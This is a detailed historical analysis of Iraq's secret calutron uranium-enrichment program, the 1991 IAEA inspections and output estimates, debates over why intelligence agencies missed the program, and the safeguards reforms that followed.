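By August, inspectors had established that Iraq was enriching uranium, but Iraq still denied having a weapons program. The sixth inspection team, 45 specialists led by Kay, went to Baghdad in September to look for records. Earlier teams had found almost no documents at any site, because the program's staff had been moving their files since the inspections began.

Acting on intelligence tips, the team entered a design centre on 23 September and found reports on an implosion weapon and its supporting experiments. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force and kept them for about six hours. They later admitted using the time to catalogue the reports and remove those on weapons design. But they missed a few, and the inspectors had kept others.

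The next day the team found the program's personnel and purchasing records in offices across the street from hotels that inspectors had used for months. Iraqi forces held the team in the parking lot until 28 September. While held there, team members read some documents to headquarters over the telephone and photographed others. The team left with about 70,000 pages.

These papers tied PC-3, the organisation behind the calutrons, to the design of a bomb. They weakened Iraq's claim that the enrichment had a civilian purpose, which was possible in principle. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, an FAS digest of the agency's findings, dates Iraq's first admission of weapons research to mid-October. A week later Iraq conceded that it had built a site called Al Atheer partly for that work.

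The papers also included progress reports on the calutrons, so inspectors no longer had to rely on what Iraqi scientists told them about the machines' performance. But the papers contained nothing on centrifuges. Iraq said that another organisation had run that program and kept its own files, and that those files had been destroyed.

### Eight machines out of seventy

The design for Tarmiya had two stages. Seventy large separators would enrich natural uranium to between 12 and 20 percent (sources differ), and 20 smaller ones would raise that product to 93 percent. When the war began, Iraq had run eight of the large separators and none of the smaller ones. Workers were assembling another 17 large separators, and five more were ready to install. Some reports from the summer of 1991 mention about 30 separators at Tarmiya, which is the total of these three groups of large machines.

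Even the eight worked only intermittently. Iraq later said it had stopped them on 15 December 1990, a month before the bombing. Davis and Kay reported that the eight had produced about 600 grams of uranium in total, at an average of 4 percent uranium-235. In its 1997 account, the IAEA gave Iraq's revised figures of 685 grams at 3 percent. The older prototypes at Tuwaitha had made another 640 grams at an average of 7.2 percent.

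Iraq's uranium was far from bomb material in both enrichment and quantity. The 685 grams produced at Tarmiya, at 3 percent enrichment, contained about 21 grams of uranium-235. Al-Anbari stated that each large separator was designed to collect 14.5 grams of uranium-235 a month, so one machine should have collected that much in about six weeks. The uranium from both sites together contained about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of the IAEA's significant quantity, and nearly all of that uranium was at low enrichment. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq had obtained uranium enriched above 10 percent only in amounts of less than a gram.

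The IAEA put Tarmiya's output at about 20 percent of design, in both weight and enrichment, and considered this normal for a plant that was still starting up. The prototype results were more worrying for the engineers, because start-up problems could not explain them all. According to the captured progress reports, none of the separators developed at Tuwaitha for the production design ever exceeded 20 percent of its theoretical capacity, although the larger ones had been running for years.

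A lack of working calutrons, rather than a lack of feed, held back enrichment. At Al Jesira, near Mosul, Iraq had built a plant to make uranium tetrachloride, the compound that calutrons use as feed. The plant ran for 72 hours in February 1990, made 1.2 tonnes and then closed for repairs. Iraq never restarted it and had no need to, because 70 calutrons would have used only about 3 tonnes a year and a pilot plant at Tuwaitha could make 20 to 40 kilograms a day.

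### Forty kilograms, twelve, three

In the summer of 1991, the public heard very different figures. On 11 June the Washington Times quoted officials as saying that Iraq had secretly made 40 kilograms of HEU and planned to build a bomb that year. Media reports attributed the 40-kilogram figure to the defector. An American official told Albright and Hibbs that the defector had "no first-hand knowledge" of how much the machines could have produced, and compared him to a car worker who fits one component and then vouches for the car's top speed.

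In July, officials leaked a second estimate, of about 12 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, to the New York Times and the Washington Post, which reported it as possibly enough for a bomb. The press reports did not mention that the figure was a worst case. It mainly assumed that Iraq had started making HEU very soon after it began work on calutrons in the 1980s, and that Iraqi machines performed far better than experts at the US national laboratories thought possible. Albright and Hibbs found that neither assumption had any evidence behind it.

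In mid-July the inspectors reached a "best estimate" of at most 3 kilograms. This too was an upper limit, because they assumed that the calutrons at Tuwaitha had run continuously for at least two years at a very high rate of output.

The IAEA's eventual finding was lower still. In 1997 the agency reported no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material, counting HEU and plutonium together.

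The estimates fell as investigators gradually replaced assumptions about how long the machines had run and how well they had performed with records. Each early figure was based on what a set of machines could produce and on the assumption that Iraq had been producing that much for years. The leaks came while the administration was pressing for tougher action against Saddam Hussein, which helps explain why the highest figures were repeated most widely. But a worst case was a defensible starting point in June 1991, when nobody outside Iraq knew how many calutrons it had or when they had been switched on.

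Iraq supplied many of the final figures itself, so their reliability depends on how well they were checked. Besides using the progress reports and visiting factories, inspectors audited Iraq's uranium. Just under 3 tonnes of natural uranium remained unaccounted for, about 1.5 percent of the stock that Iraq had processed or moved. Waste, bomb damage and ordinary losses could explain the gap. Even if Iraq had hidden all of the missing uranium and extracted all the uranium-235 in it, the yield would have been about 21 kilograms, a little less than one significant quantity. The IAEA still declined to give an absolute assurance because it could not rule out an undetected duplicate plant.

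### What Tarmiya would have produced

Estimates of Tarmiya's yearly output at full strength agree better than they appear to.

| Source | Projected yearly output | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Anbari | 12.2 kg of uranium-235, in 102 kg of uranium at 12 percent | 70 large separators at design level, no second stage |
| exportcontrols.info | 10–15 kg of weapon-grade uranium | Full operation by the mid-1990s, natural uranium feed |
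| IAEA | 15 kg of uranium at 93 percent | Both stages at design level, natural uranium feed |
| Albright and Hibbs, quoting a US official | Up to 20 kg of HEU | Full operation |
| Davis and Kay | 15–30 kg of uranium above 90 percent | Design level |

At 14.5 grams a month each, 70 separators collect 14.5 × 12 × 70 = 12,180 grams of uranium-235 a year. The IAEA's 15 kilograms of 93 percent uranium contains about 14 kilograms of uranium-235, so the lowest figures from the two sides differed by less than 2 kilograms. Their main dispute was over purpose. Iraq wanted the IAEA to describe the output as uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, and called making highly enriched uranium an option for later. Iraq's later account of its 1981 strategy gives the goal as 15 kilograms a year at 93 percent. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, gives a range with that figure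 as its upper end.

Davis and Kay probably assumed better feed for their 30-kilogram figure. The IAEA calculated that a plant fed with low-enriched uranium could more than double its output, but Iraq could not produce this feed because its diffusion project had failed. It held almost 1.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent, bought from Italy, but this was under safeguards. The twin plant at Ash Sharqat was about 80 percent built, and the IAEA found no sign that it had ever contained a separator.

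The number of bombs this represents depends on how much uranium each bomb is assumed to need. Davis and Kay equated 15 to 30 kilograms a year with one or two bombs. If each bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's "significant quantity", a plant with the output the agency projected would take almost two years to produce enough for one.

### How long until a bomb

In July 1991, inspectors estimated that Iraq's calutron facilities had been 6 to 18 months from operation when they were bombed. A year later, Davis and Kay wrote that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb, which, counting from January 1991, means between the summer of 1992 and the summer of 1993. Albright, who had more of the Iraqi records, thought Iraq would have reached large-scale production only by the mid-1990s.

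The later date fits Iraq's progress better. By Al-Anbari's account, engineers installed the first eight separators between February and September 1990, or one a month. At that pace, they would have installed the seventieth around the end of 1995. To meet even the longer limit of 30 months, they would have had to double the pace, and they would still have needed time to make the uranium. Stopping at 25 machines would not have helped much, because at design level these would have collected just over 4 kilograms of uranium-235 a year.

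The pace might have picked up, since crews were working on 17 separators at once when the war stopped them. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 up to design level. Very little of the earlier work had gone well, so their estimate of 18 to 30 months is best read as the time Iraq would have needed if the remaining work went smoothly.

Albright judged that Iraq might have had a workable explosive design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved its remaining problems. The weapons team would then have waited years for uranium from Tarmiya, unless Iraq got it from somewhere else.

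### The centrifuges

In its July declaration, Iraq admitted to having one model centrifuge that had separated a small amount of uranium, and about half a kilogram of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Albright and Hibbs noticed that this description implied an old and troublesome design, and suspected that Iraq was hiding a better one.

Iraq also bought far more centrifuge material than one laboratory model would need. Davis and Kay listed enough aluminium tube for 2,500 centrifuge housings and enough magnet cores for 10,000 motors. The IAEA later traced 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used for rotors. Davis and Kay worried that inspectors had yet to find a hidden plant.

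Iraq disclosed most of the remaining details only after August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the program, fled to Jordan. It then confirmed that Rashdiya had been the centrifuge headquarters since 1987 and disclosed that it had considered a site at Taji for a cascade of up to a thousand centrifuges. The IAEA concluded in its final assessment that Iraq had a tested single-cylinder prototype and was close to, or well on the way to, success in building and testing cascades.

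Iraq had bought supplies for thousands of centrifuges but had made only about 8 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas they enrich. It had no program to make the gas in industrial quantities with the same priority as the centrifuge program. Assuming that one significant quantity requires about 5 tonnes of natural uranium, a centrifuge plant would need more than 7 tonnes of the gas to produce it. Iraq could probably have fixed this shortage faster than its engineers could have learned to run a cascade, because the chemistry was known and Iraq had bought drawings for a reactor suitable for making the gas.

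### The crash plan

Kamel's departure also led to the disclosure of Iraq's August 1990 crash plan to make a bomb from the safeguarded HEU in its reactor fuel. The work involved extracting the HEU, enriching some of it further, and converting it to metal.

The IAEA put the fuel at almost 50 kilograms of HEU before irradiation. At the enrichment levels that Iraq declared, this is about 39 kilograms of uranium-235, although some accounts give 48. Not all of it was equally useful. Using Iraq's figures, Albright and Hibbs divided it roughly as follows:

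- 13.7 kilograms of unused Soviet fuel at 80 percent
- 12.3 kilograms of French fuel at 93 percent, nearly all lightly irradiated
- 4.4 kilograms of partly used Soviet fuel at 80 percent, in the reactor core
- 14.9 kilograms of spent Soviet fuel, originally at 80 percent
- 4.5 kilograms at 36 percent, which is much less useful for a weapon

The first three items contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, just over one significant quantity. This would have been enough for one bomb, with little to spare for losses, and Iraq could not have repeated it.

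Iraq had some of the skills needed to recover HEU from the fuel. Its chemists had already recovered about 5 grams of plutonium from irradiated material in three campaigns, and its metallurgists had made more than a tonne of natural uranium metal. The IAEA concluded that Iraq was able to recover the HEU by January 1991. Bombs then wrecked Tuwaitha, and during the raids Iraqi staff moved irradiated fuel to pits in nearby farmland. In May they showed the first inspection team where it was. Iraq had prepared to divert the fuel but had not done so, since inspectors eventually accounted for all of it.

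Safeguards might not have prevented the diversion. IAEA inspectors verified the fuel on 19 and 20 November 1990, three months after Iraq adopted the plan. They found every item in place, so they had no reason to suspect anything. At two visits a year, the next would have been due around May. Iraq could have started dissolving fuel the day after the inspectors left, and the agency assumed for planning purposes that turning irradiated fuel into weapon parts would take one to three months.

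The main constraint on the crash plan was developing the weapon itself. Carson Mark, a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, estimated that a large and competent new project would need at least a year of intensive work to produce a device. Iraq had already done some work by August 1990, but the seventh inspection team found that it had not yet achieved a practical implosion system.

In September 1991, Albright and Hibbs thought Iraq might not have intended to divert its small stock of reactor fuel, because it had apparently spent billions of dollars on calutrons that would give it a renewable supply of HEU. Their reasoning was sensible if Iraq had only one plan, but it wanted both a long-term supply from Tarmiya and, once it expected a war, a single bomb quickly.

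The calutrons were the greatest surprise of 1991, but Iraq's fastest way to a bomb was the fuel that inspectors had been counting for years, which could have supplied the material within months. The centrifuges that intelligence agencies expected were perhaps a few years behind the calutrons but, once working, would have been cheaper to run and easier to hide. If an agency had guessed in 1985 that the calutron program existed and moved its analysts there from the fuel and the centrifuges, it would have lost sight of both those dangers. The fuel remained a concern until February 1994, when the last shipment left Iraq.

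## Competing explanations of the failure

In the summer of 1991, a US intelligence official gave Albright and Hibbs two possible explanations for the missed calutrons. "Either we really screwed up and missed it," the official said, or the Iraqis had not got far enough. Both explanations have some merit, since Tarmiya had barely started up and no foreign agency is known to have understood what its buildings were for.

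Later writers have blamed a fixed idea of how a modern state enriches uranium, a shortage of information, American policy toward Iraq, the barrier between the IAEA and intelligence agencies, and Iraqi deception, and several blame more than one of these. André Gsponer, the physicist who had worked out the purpose of the Iraqi visit to CERN, and his colleague Jean-Pierre Hurni doubt that there was a failure. They think Western agencies knew about the calutrons and kept it secret.

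### A fixed idea of how Iraq would enrich uranium

The usual explanation is that analysts fixated on the modern method of enrichment. Erkman and colleagues quote a 1992 article in which Albright and Hibbs wrote that Western agencies knew Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, but concentrated on centrifuges, which several developed countries were using, and "missed the calutron effort completely". Davis and Kay said the IAEA and independent experts made the same mistake. They added that even after inspectors had begun to uncover the program, some specialists found it hard to believe that Iraq had staked so much on such an unpromising method.

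In a talk, Kay (1993) described "mirror imaging," the habit among analysts of assuming that other countries will do something the way their own country did it. He had seen it among his own inspectors. At Al Atheer, the main site for designing and testing the bomb, a man of about 35 from an American weapons laboratory told him after a few hours that the place could not be what Kay thought, because nobody could handle radioactive material in those rooms and meet current US workplace safety rules. Other scientists thought a test bunker had too few instruments to be one. Kay had them look at old American test sites, which had been just as crude.

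In the last years before the war, analysts interpreted ambiguous evidence as signs of centrifuge work, as would be expected if they were fixated on centrifuges. Customs officers apparently linked the large vacuum pumps to centrifuges, and Tarmiya was listed as a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. The July 1991 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times drew the same conclusion within days of Iraq's declaration, saying that American intelligence had perhaps seen the activity but had not recognised it.

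Mirror imaging explains the assessments of the early 1980s less well. The 1983 assessment published by the National Security Archive expected Iraq to make plutonium, and CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (1985) still did. The 1985 paper put Iraq at least a decade away from facilities that could support a weapons program. It admitted having no firm evidence of Iraq's weapons goals or strategy, and inferred a strategy from Iraq's purchases and the steps other would-be nuclear states had taken. This was close to mirror imaging, except that analysts were comparing Iraq with other developing countries rather than with their own.

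The visible evidence pointed to plutonium. The CIA counted 414 Iraqis who had trained in France and Italy, 250 of them in reactor operations and 16 in reprocessing. Some evidence also hinted at enrichment. In late 1981 Iraq had asked an Italian firm for a laboratory to make uranium hexafluoride, and European companies had supplied lasers that might have been for enrichment research. But calutrons do not use hexafluoride, so even an analyst who took the request seriously would have looked for a different enrichment method.

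Iraq did little work on centrifuges until 1987, and analysts took them up when German machines and experts gave them good reason to, so analysts cannot have been fixated on centrifuges for the whole decade. Throughout it, however, they assumed that Iraq depended on foreign suppliers. In 1985 the CIA wrote that Iraq would need extensive foreign help with virtually every part of the nuclear cycle, and that fear of losing this help should keep it from violating safeguards. An analyst who believed that would watch reactor contracts in 1985 and rotor machines in 1989, and would not expect much in either year from electromagnetic enrichment, because Iraqi workshops could build most of the equipment themselves.

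### Too little information

Houston Hawkins of Los Alamos gave a simpler explanation in *Déjà Vu All Over Again*, attributing the failure more to a lack of evidence than to a misreading of it. In his account, the laboratories and agencies that assessed Iraq in 1990 had very little information and did not know how large the program was.

If analysts lacked information in general, they should have made mistakes even about the routes they were watching, and the record shows that they did. Agencies missed the real site of the centrifuge headquarters, at Rashdiya, and the crash plan for the reactor fuel. Target planners missed at least four-fifths of the program's sites. A prejudice against calutrons cannot explain any of these misses, which are the best evidence that the failure went beyond the choice of route.

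Kay said few Iraqis talked because the regime punished defectors' relatives. Inspectors had seized Iraqi files on defectors, and 85 percent of the people in them had never gone to Western authorities. The engineer who revealed the calutrons had staged his own death on the road to Mosul. According to Kay, a journalist published the story less than two months later, and the regime killed the engineer's family down to second cousins. Staff also had good reasons to stay, since the program paid well and kept them out of the army during the war with Iran.

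The United States also passed up at least one chance to get closer to the program. *Iraq's calutrons* (Gsponer, 2001) quotes the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson, who visited Iraq in 1982. Jafar asked for a loan of separated isotopes from Oak Ridge for a physics experiment, and Wilson took the request to the US Department of Energy. He pointed out that a scientific collaborator could go with the isotopes and report to any intelligence agency he wished. The government refused because no official wanted to appear to be helping Iraq. The collaborator probably would not have seen the calutron work, given how carefully the staff at Tuwaitha managed inspectors, but he would have spent time with Jafar, who ran it.

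This explanation is hard to reconcile with the size of the program. Kay remarked that intelligence officers normally expect to find out about a program with 20,000 employees and large plants all over a country, and expect only small programs to stay secret. Information was also short partly because of what agencies had decided to look for. Iraq bought ordinary vacuum equipment, machine tools and electronics in the numbers that an industrial plant needs, but analysts could have noticed this only if they had decided to count such purchases. Davis and Kay left open whether the numbers should have made analysts suspicious.

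### American policy toward Iraq

During Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, the United States favored Iraq and gave it satellite intelligence. Davis and Kay thought this "may have made things easier for Iraq". Albright was more critical in *A Proliferation Primer* (1993), arguing in a passage reproduced by Erkman and colleagues that Western governments "did not aggressively pursue leads" about the nuclear program or do much to impede it. He thought their agencies had not seen the whole program but knew enough before the invasion of Kuwait to justify some kind of intervention.

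The trade record supports him. In *Testimony* to the Senate Banking Committee, Milhollin (1992) said that American exports had helped Iraq's effort to build weapons of mass destruction. Kay described a case in which the Commerce Department licensed a shipment to Iraq without consulting the Defense Department because it expected Defense to object. Nobody had told intelligence analysts about the sale, so they could not pass the information on. Kay said there were similar stories in Britain.

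Yet the CIA's analysts did not play down Iraq's ambitions to suit US policy. In 1985 they wrote that Iraq was using European middlemen to get round American export controls, and that Saddam Hussein had long advocated an "Islamic bomb". Political concerns are more evident in their warnings that another Israeli raid on Tuwaitha would draw the United States into an Iraqi-led campaign to expel Israel from the IAEA and would damage relations with moderate Arab states. A government with those worries had little desire to confront Iraq over its nuclear work.

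The invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 offers a rough test of whether political reluctance was the main obstacle. It abruptly ended the tilt toward Iraq, and by November President Bush was citing the nuclear threat as a reason to act. If reluctance had been the main obstacle, analysts who were now free to look, and under pressure to find something, should have made progress. They are not known to have identified a single calutron site in the five and a half months before the bombing. Albright could fairly reply that recruiting sources and following up leads takes years, and that five months could not make up for a decade. Even so, his argument concerns what governments did with their general knowledge of the nuclear program. It explains why they let so much equipment through, but not why the people who studied the intercepted equipment had the wrong machine in mind.

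### The barrier between the IAEA and the agencies

IAEA inspectors could enter Tuwaitha but lacked the intelligence held by agencies that had no access to the site. Each side later blamed the other. Jon Jennekens, the IAEA's former head of safeguards, complained in 1993 that the Americans and British had known what Saddam was up to, because they had run a sting operation against Iraqi buyers of precision timing devices, but had never told the IAEA secretariat. Erkman and colleagues treat his statement as a sign of how much the agencies withheld. But if he meant the March 1990 sting over detonator parts, newspapers had covered it, so the IAEA could have learned of it without the agencies' help.

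Kay, who had worked at the IAEA, called it a shared failure. He thought the United States had been "derelict" in not telling the IAEA what it knew. He also rejected the excuse that nobody had told the agency there was anything else to see. Tuwaitha had some 80 buildings besides the three places IAEA inspectors visited, and the inspectors never asked to enter any of those buildings. Kay pointed out that even a refusal would have been useful information.

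Inspectors had little encouragement to ask Iraq about its other buildings. Davis and Kay mention annoyance with Israel inside the IAEA after the Osirak raid, and this may have worked in Iraq's favour. An inspector who pressed Iraq would have seemed to side with the country that had bombed a safeguarded reactor.

If the intelligence agencies and the IAEA had cooperated in the 1980s, they would probably have learned much sooner that Iraq was hiding something at Tuwaitha, but they would still have had to work out what it was. The agencies could not have told the IAEA about calutrons, because they did not know about them, and the inspectors had seen nothing that they could have passed back. The first inspection of Tarmiya suggests that sharing information might not have been enough, since that team had both access and the agencies' summaries and still left without knowing what the plant was for.

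### Iraqi deception

Kay gave deception a large share of the blame. He said that Iraq had learned to defeat American satellites partly from intelligence the United States had shared with it, and partly from key satellite secrets that Christopher Boyce, an American, sold to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Some of those secrets later reached Iraq. East German advisers helped the Iraqis use what they learned.

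His account of Tarmiya is the most important piece of evidence on the failure. When the war broke out, American intelligence had a very low-quality report from a human source that Tarmiya might be a nuclear site. Photo interpreters examined the site and did not believe the report because they saw no security fences, anti-aircraft guns or incoming power lines, and thought it looked like any other industrial complex near Baghdad. Planners put Tarmiya on a secondary target list.

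Deception explains this episode well, because the interpreters examined Tarmiya but rejected it for lacking the usual signs, which Iraq had removed or hidden. Kay's distances should be treated with some caution. In the talk he said that the buried power line ran for 25 kilometres, but he and Davis had written the year before that it came from a substation several kilometres away. He also put the military exclusion zone at 50 kilometres around a plant that was only 45 kilometres from Baghdad. He may have misremembered while speaking, but the explanation does not depend on the distances.

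The Iraqis hid only part of the program. The transformer buildings and the chemical works stood in plain view. The deception succeeded because interpreters used a standard list of signs of an important site, and because the agencies had no better source inside the program to contradict them.

### The claim that the agencies knew

Gsponer and Hurni (1995) argue that none of these explanations is needed. They suggest that one can see the 1991 inspections as a cover-up, in which intelligence agencies used the IAEA to "discover" what they already knew. Their evidence comes down to this:

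- Gsponer recognised Iraq's interest in calutrons in 1979, and the heads of delegation at the 1980 treaty conference received his paper on the danger. It is improbable, they say, that only a few isolated people understood.
- The program cost more than $10 billion and employed at least 10,000 people, too many to stay hidden.
- The official story depends on two defectors, one who revealed the calutrons and one who led inspectors to the documents.
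- President Bush suggested before the war that Iraq was close to a bomb, and his government must have had something to show the countries it wanted as allies.

They also propose a motive. Israel had suffered serious political damage for bombing Osirak before Iraq had made a weapon, so a government that meant to stop proliferation by force would do better to wait for an unmistakable case. There was no such case until Iraq began installing large calutrons at Tarmiya, and it invaded Kuwait soon afterward.

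Gsponer later cited unpublished American studies from the late 1970s, which had concluded that a country with a secret program could use calutrons to turn low-enriched uranium into HEU. He also cited Khidhir Hamza's 1999 statement that Jafar had brought CERN's whole library of magnet design programs home with him in 1974. Hamza's statement supports Gsponer's important claim that Iraq's interest in the method predated the Osirak raid, but it has no bearing on what any intelligence agency knew. Gsponer does not report that the American studies named Iraq.

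The rest of the argument rests largely on how improbable it seems that a program of that size escaped attention, or that nobody else understood what Gsponer understood. The program did attract attention, in that agencies knew Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, but they could know that without knowing how. Bush's warning about the bomb came from a worst case based on reactor fuel, which required no knowledge of calutrons. The reaction of Gsponer's former colleagues suggests that others did not share his understanding. When a Geneva newspaper told his story in 1995, the Nobel laureate Jack Steinberger, who worked at CERN, wrote that Jafar had had no Iraqi military motives or connections during his time there. By Gsponer's account, none of the CERN staff who wrote to complain asked to see his evidence. If physicists did not want to believe it four years after inspectors had found the machines,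 it is easy to see how his warning could have been ignored in 1980.

Three facts count directly against concealment:

- **The bombing.** Two hours into the air war, Bush announced that the United States was determined to destroy Iraq's nuclear potential. Yet planners had made Tarmiya only a secondary target, and after the first chance strike on it, 48 hours passed before anyone photographed the damage.
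- **The public case for war.** A picture of Tarmiya with a correct caption would have been the administration's best argument in November 1990. Instead, two of its senior members said that there was no new evidence.
- **The secret record.** The CIA's study of March 1991, which the National Security Archive lists as top secret, still put an Iraqi bomb in the late 1990s. Its authors were writing for officials with high clearances and had no reason to deceive them.

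Someone in a Western government may well have had some relevant information, perhaps Gsponer's paper in a delegation's files, but that falls far short of a policy of concealment. A defender of the concealment theory could argue that a handful of people kept the secret even from the CIA's own weapons analysts and the officers who chose the targets. But those people then did nothing with their knowledge, although the supposed purpose of waiting was to destroy the program.

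### Would an open-minded analyst have found the calutrons?

The fixation argument implies that an analyst without the prejudice would have done better. One way to test this is to imagine a Washington analyst who considered every workable enrichment method, had all the evidence held anywhere in the government, and was otherwise no cleverer than the real analysts.

| Date | Evidence that the government may have held | What this analyst could have concluded |
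|---|---|---|
| Early 1985 | Reactor training, uranium purchases, orders for lasers | Calutrons are possible, but nothing points to them |
| End of 1989 | The order for 27 large vacuum pumps, and photographs of Tarmiya if anyone had taken them | Calutrons are plausible, and it is worth looking for a plant |
| Mid-January 1991 | The weak report on Tarmiya and the particles from freed hostages | Calutrons are a serious possibility, perhaps a probable one |
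| Late January 1991 | Photographs of Iraqis clearing the damaged hall | Tarmiya is very likely a calutron plant |

For most of the 1980s, then, being more open-minded would have done little to help analysts find the program. Iraq did its calutron work indoors at Tuwaitha, and the few outsiders who had seen signs of it did not work for intelligence agencies. An analyst could have listed calutrons as a possibility, as Los Alamos had done for countries in general in 1982, but would have had no reason to rank them first.

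Even if analysts had been looking at Tarmiya and had been open to other enrichment methods, they might still have missed the program. The interpreters rejected the site partly because they saw no power lines leading to it. Calutrons need so much power that this was much stronger evidence against them than against centrifuges. An analyst who understood calutrons well but trusted the interpreters would therefore have ruled them out more confidently than one who knew less. To identify the site correctly, the analyst would have had to notice the rows of transformers and ask where their electricity came from. Checking for such signs would also have meant investigating many innocent factories.

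The clearest case in which a fixed idea made the difference came after the first rockets hit the main hall. Kay said the photographs showed five huge cranes, more than a hundred people and "something that looked like giant frisbees" coming out of the wreckage. Planners did not know what they were looking at and ordered the site destroyed, on the principle that in wartime it is safer to bomb first and understand later. A few months later, analysts recognised discs that looked much the same outside Tuwaitha, but only because the defector had led them to expect magnets. The comparison is not perfect, since the planners in January were busy with a war and Kay was describing the pictures with hindsight.

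The word "fixation" covers three separate mistakes. One is failing to think of electromagnetic enrichment as a route to a bomb. The US government as a whole did not make this mistake, since American studies in the late 1970s and the Los Alamos report of 1982 had all described calutrons as a possible route. Los Alamos was also one of the two laboratories that the intelligence agencies relied on in 1990. But no released assessment of Iraq mentions the method, so the idea seems either not to have reached the people writing about Iraq or not to have persuaded them.

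The record best supports a different explanation, that analysts failed to look for electromagnetic enrichment. Nobody is known to have drawn up a list of calutron parts and checked Iraq's orders against it, or searched photographs for halls with unusually large electricity supplies.

However, people did look at Tarmiya and failed to recognise what they saw. Before the war, this was mostly because of Iraqi concealment and a rigid checklist. In late January, their expectations were more to blame.

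### Which explanations can be true together

Apart from the claim of concealment, the explanations are compatible because they apply to different stages of intelligence work. American policy and Iraqi terror limited what agencies collected. Divisions between the IAEA, the agencies and the export offices kept much of their information from being combined. Deception distorted some of the rest, and analysts read what was left with a fixed idea about suppliers and methods. The disagreement is over how much each factor contributed. The more evidence of calutrons the files contained before January 1991, the more the blame shifts from the collectors to the analysts. On the present record, the shortage of information looks like the larger cause until about 1989, and misreading looks more important after that.

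Several kinds of record could settle more of this if governments released them:

| Record | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Photo interpreters' notes on Tarmiya, 1987 to 1991 | Whether anyone noticed the transformers, and whether analysts failed to look or failed to recognise |
| The human source's report on Tarmiya | How early it arrived, and whether anyone followed it up |
| Lists of questions that analysts sent to collectors, 1982 to 1990 | Whether anyone asked about calutrons, and whether Iraq lost priority during its war with Iran |
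| The distribution list of the 1982 Los Alamos report | Whether analysts working on Iraq ever received the warning |
| Full texts of the assessments of Iraq from 1983, 1985 and 1989 | Whether the deleted passages discuss calutrons |
| Laboratory results for the hostage particles | Whether the government had physical evidence before the bombing began |

The laboratory results would bear most directly on Gsponer and Hurni's claim. If a laboratory reported very strongly depleted uranium before the war began on 17 January 1991, then some officials had good reason to suspect calutrons by that date, and they would have to explain why Tarmiya stayed on the secondary list. But they would have had that reason for only weeks before the war. To show that agencies had known for years, Gsponer and Hurni would need a 1980s document connecting Iraq with calutrons, and no one has produced one.

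## Inspection reforms after 1991 and the opposite error of 2002

Before the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha checked the material Iraq had declared but did not inspect the rest of the site. In 1992, the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and the agency began to accept intelligence from governments. It started a wider review of safeguards in 1993. In 1995, the Board approved the measures that existing agreements already allowed, and in 1997 it approved a new legal instrument for the measures that required additional authority.

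Most of these changes work the same way whichever enrichment method a state chooses.

### Environmental sampling

Every enrichment plant changes the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 and leaks a little uranium. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with clean cotton cloths, which they seal in bags. Laboratories then pick out individual particles and measure their isotopes. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a measurement. A government that says it has never enriched uranium has to explain the source of any particle that contains 20 percent uranium-235.

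Inspectors had taken such samples in Iraq as an emergency measure in 1991. From 1996 the IAEA took them routinely at enrichment plants and at laboratories that handle irradiated material. The method detects the product, so it would have worked at Tarmiya even if nobody had thought of calutrons. But inspectors have to reach the right building first, and Tarmiya had produced very little when the war stopped it. Particles also travel on second-hand equipment, so a government can claim that those found at a site came from elsewhere, and sometimes this is true.

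### The Additional Protocol

The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 is a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. More than 140 states have brought one into force. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with research that uses no nuclear material. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors already on the site can ask to enter any building there at two hours' notice, and elsewhere they normally give 24 hours' notice.

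At Tuwaitha, these rules would have covered the buildings that inspectors never asked to enter. Iraq would have had to list and describe building 80, which held calutron equipment. Iraq could have lied, but inspectors could then have entered the building and taken swipe samples with cotton cloths.

The protocol also requires states to declare factories that make certain equipment, including centrifuge rotors, diffusion barriers, laser systems and electromagnetic separators. A state building calutrons would therefore have to declare the work before it had processed any uranium.

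Tarmiya would have been a harder case, because it was not on a declared nuclear site. The IAEA can ask to take samples at any location it names, but it needs a reason to name one. A government can also refuse to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA this right.

### The catalogue of routes

During the 1990s the IAEA and outside experts compiled a catalogue called the Physical Model. It describes every known process for turning raw uranium into bomb material, including obsolete ones, and lists the equipment, materials and other indicators of each. It grades the indicators as strong, medium or weak by how specifically they point to one process.

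Analysts use the catalogue in what the agency calls acquisition path analysis. They start with the material and skills a state has, list the technically plausible ways it could obtain enough material for a bomb, and estimate how long each would take. They then decide what inspectors should check to detect each path. For Iraq in 1985, the list would have included the safeguarded reactor fuel, plutonium from a new reactor and several kinds of enrichment. Calutrons would have had their own entry, with indicators including large vacuum pumps, heavy magnets and an outsized power supply.

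A catalogue of known processes addresses the failure to look for calutron parts, a mistake nobody is known to have corrected before 1991. It helps less when a photo interpreter examines a plant and sees no power lines. It also can't include a process that nobody outside a secret program has thought of, although calutrons were already known outside Iraq's program.

### Export lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, agreed in 1992, covers electromagnetic separators with a total ion beam current of 50 milliamperes or more. A program would need nearly 900 beams of that strength, running without losses, to collect one significant quantity a year, so the list includes machines much too small to produce enough material for a bomb on their own.

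The list also covers some of the parts Iraq bought. It controls vacuum pumps that have openings of 38 centimetres (15 inches) or more, the range that calutrons typically use, and that reach a set pumping speed. It also controls high-voltage power supplies that deliver at least 20,000 volts and 1 ampere and hold steady to within 0.1 percent over eight hours. The Hipotronics units that Iraq bought in 1990 exceeded the voltage and current thresholds, but if their regulators were as imprecise as the company said, they might still have been exported legally under the new list.

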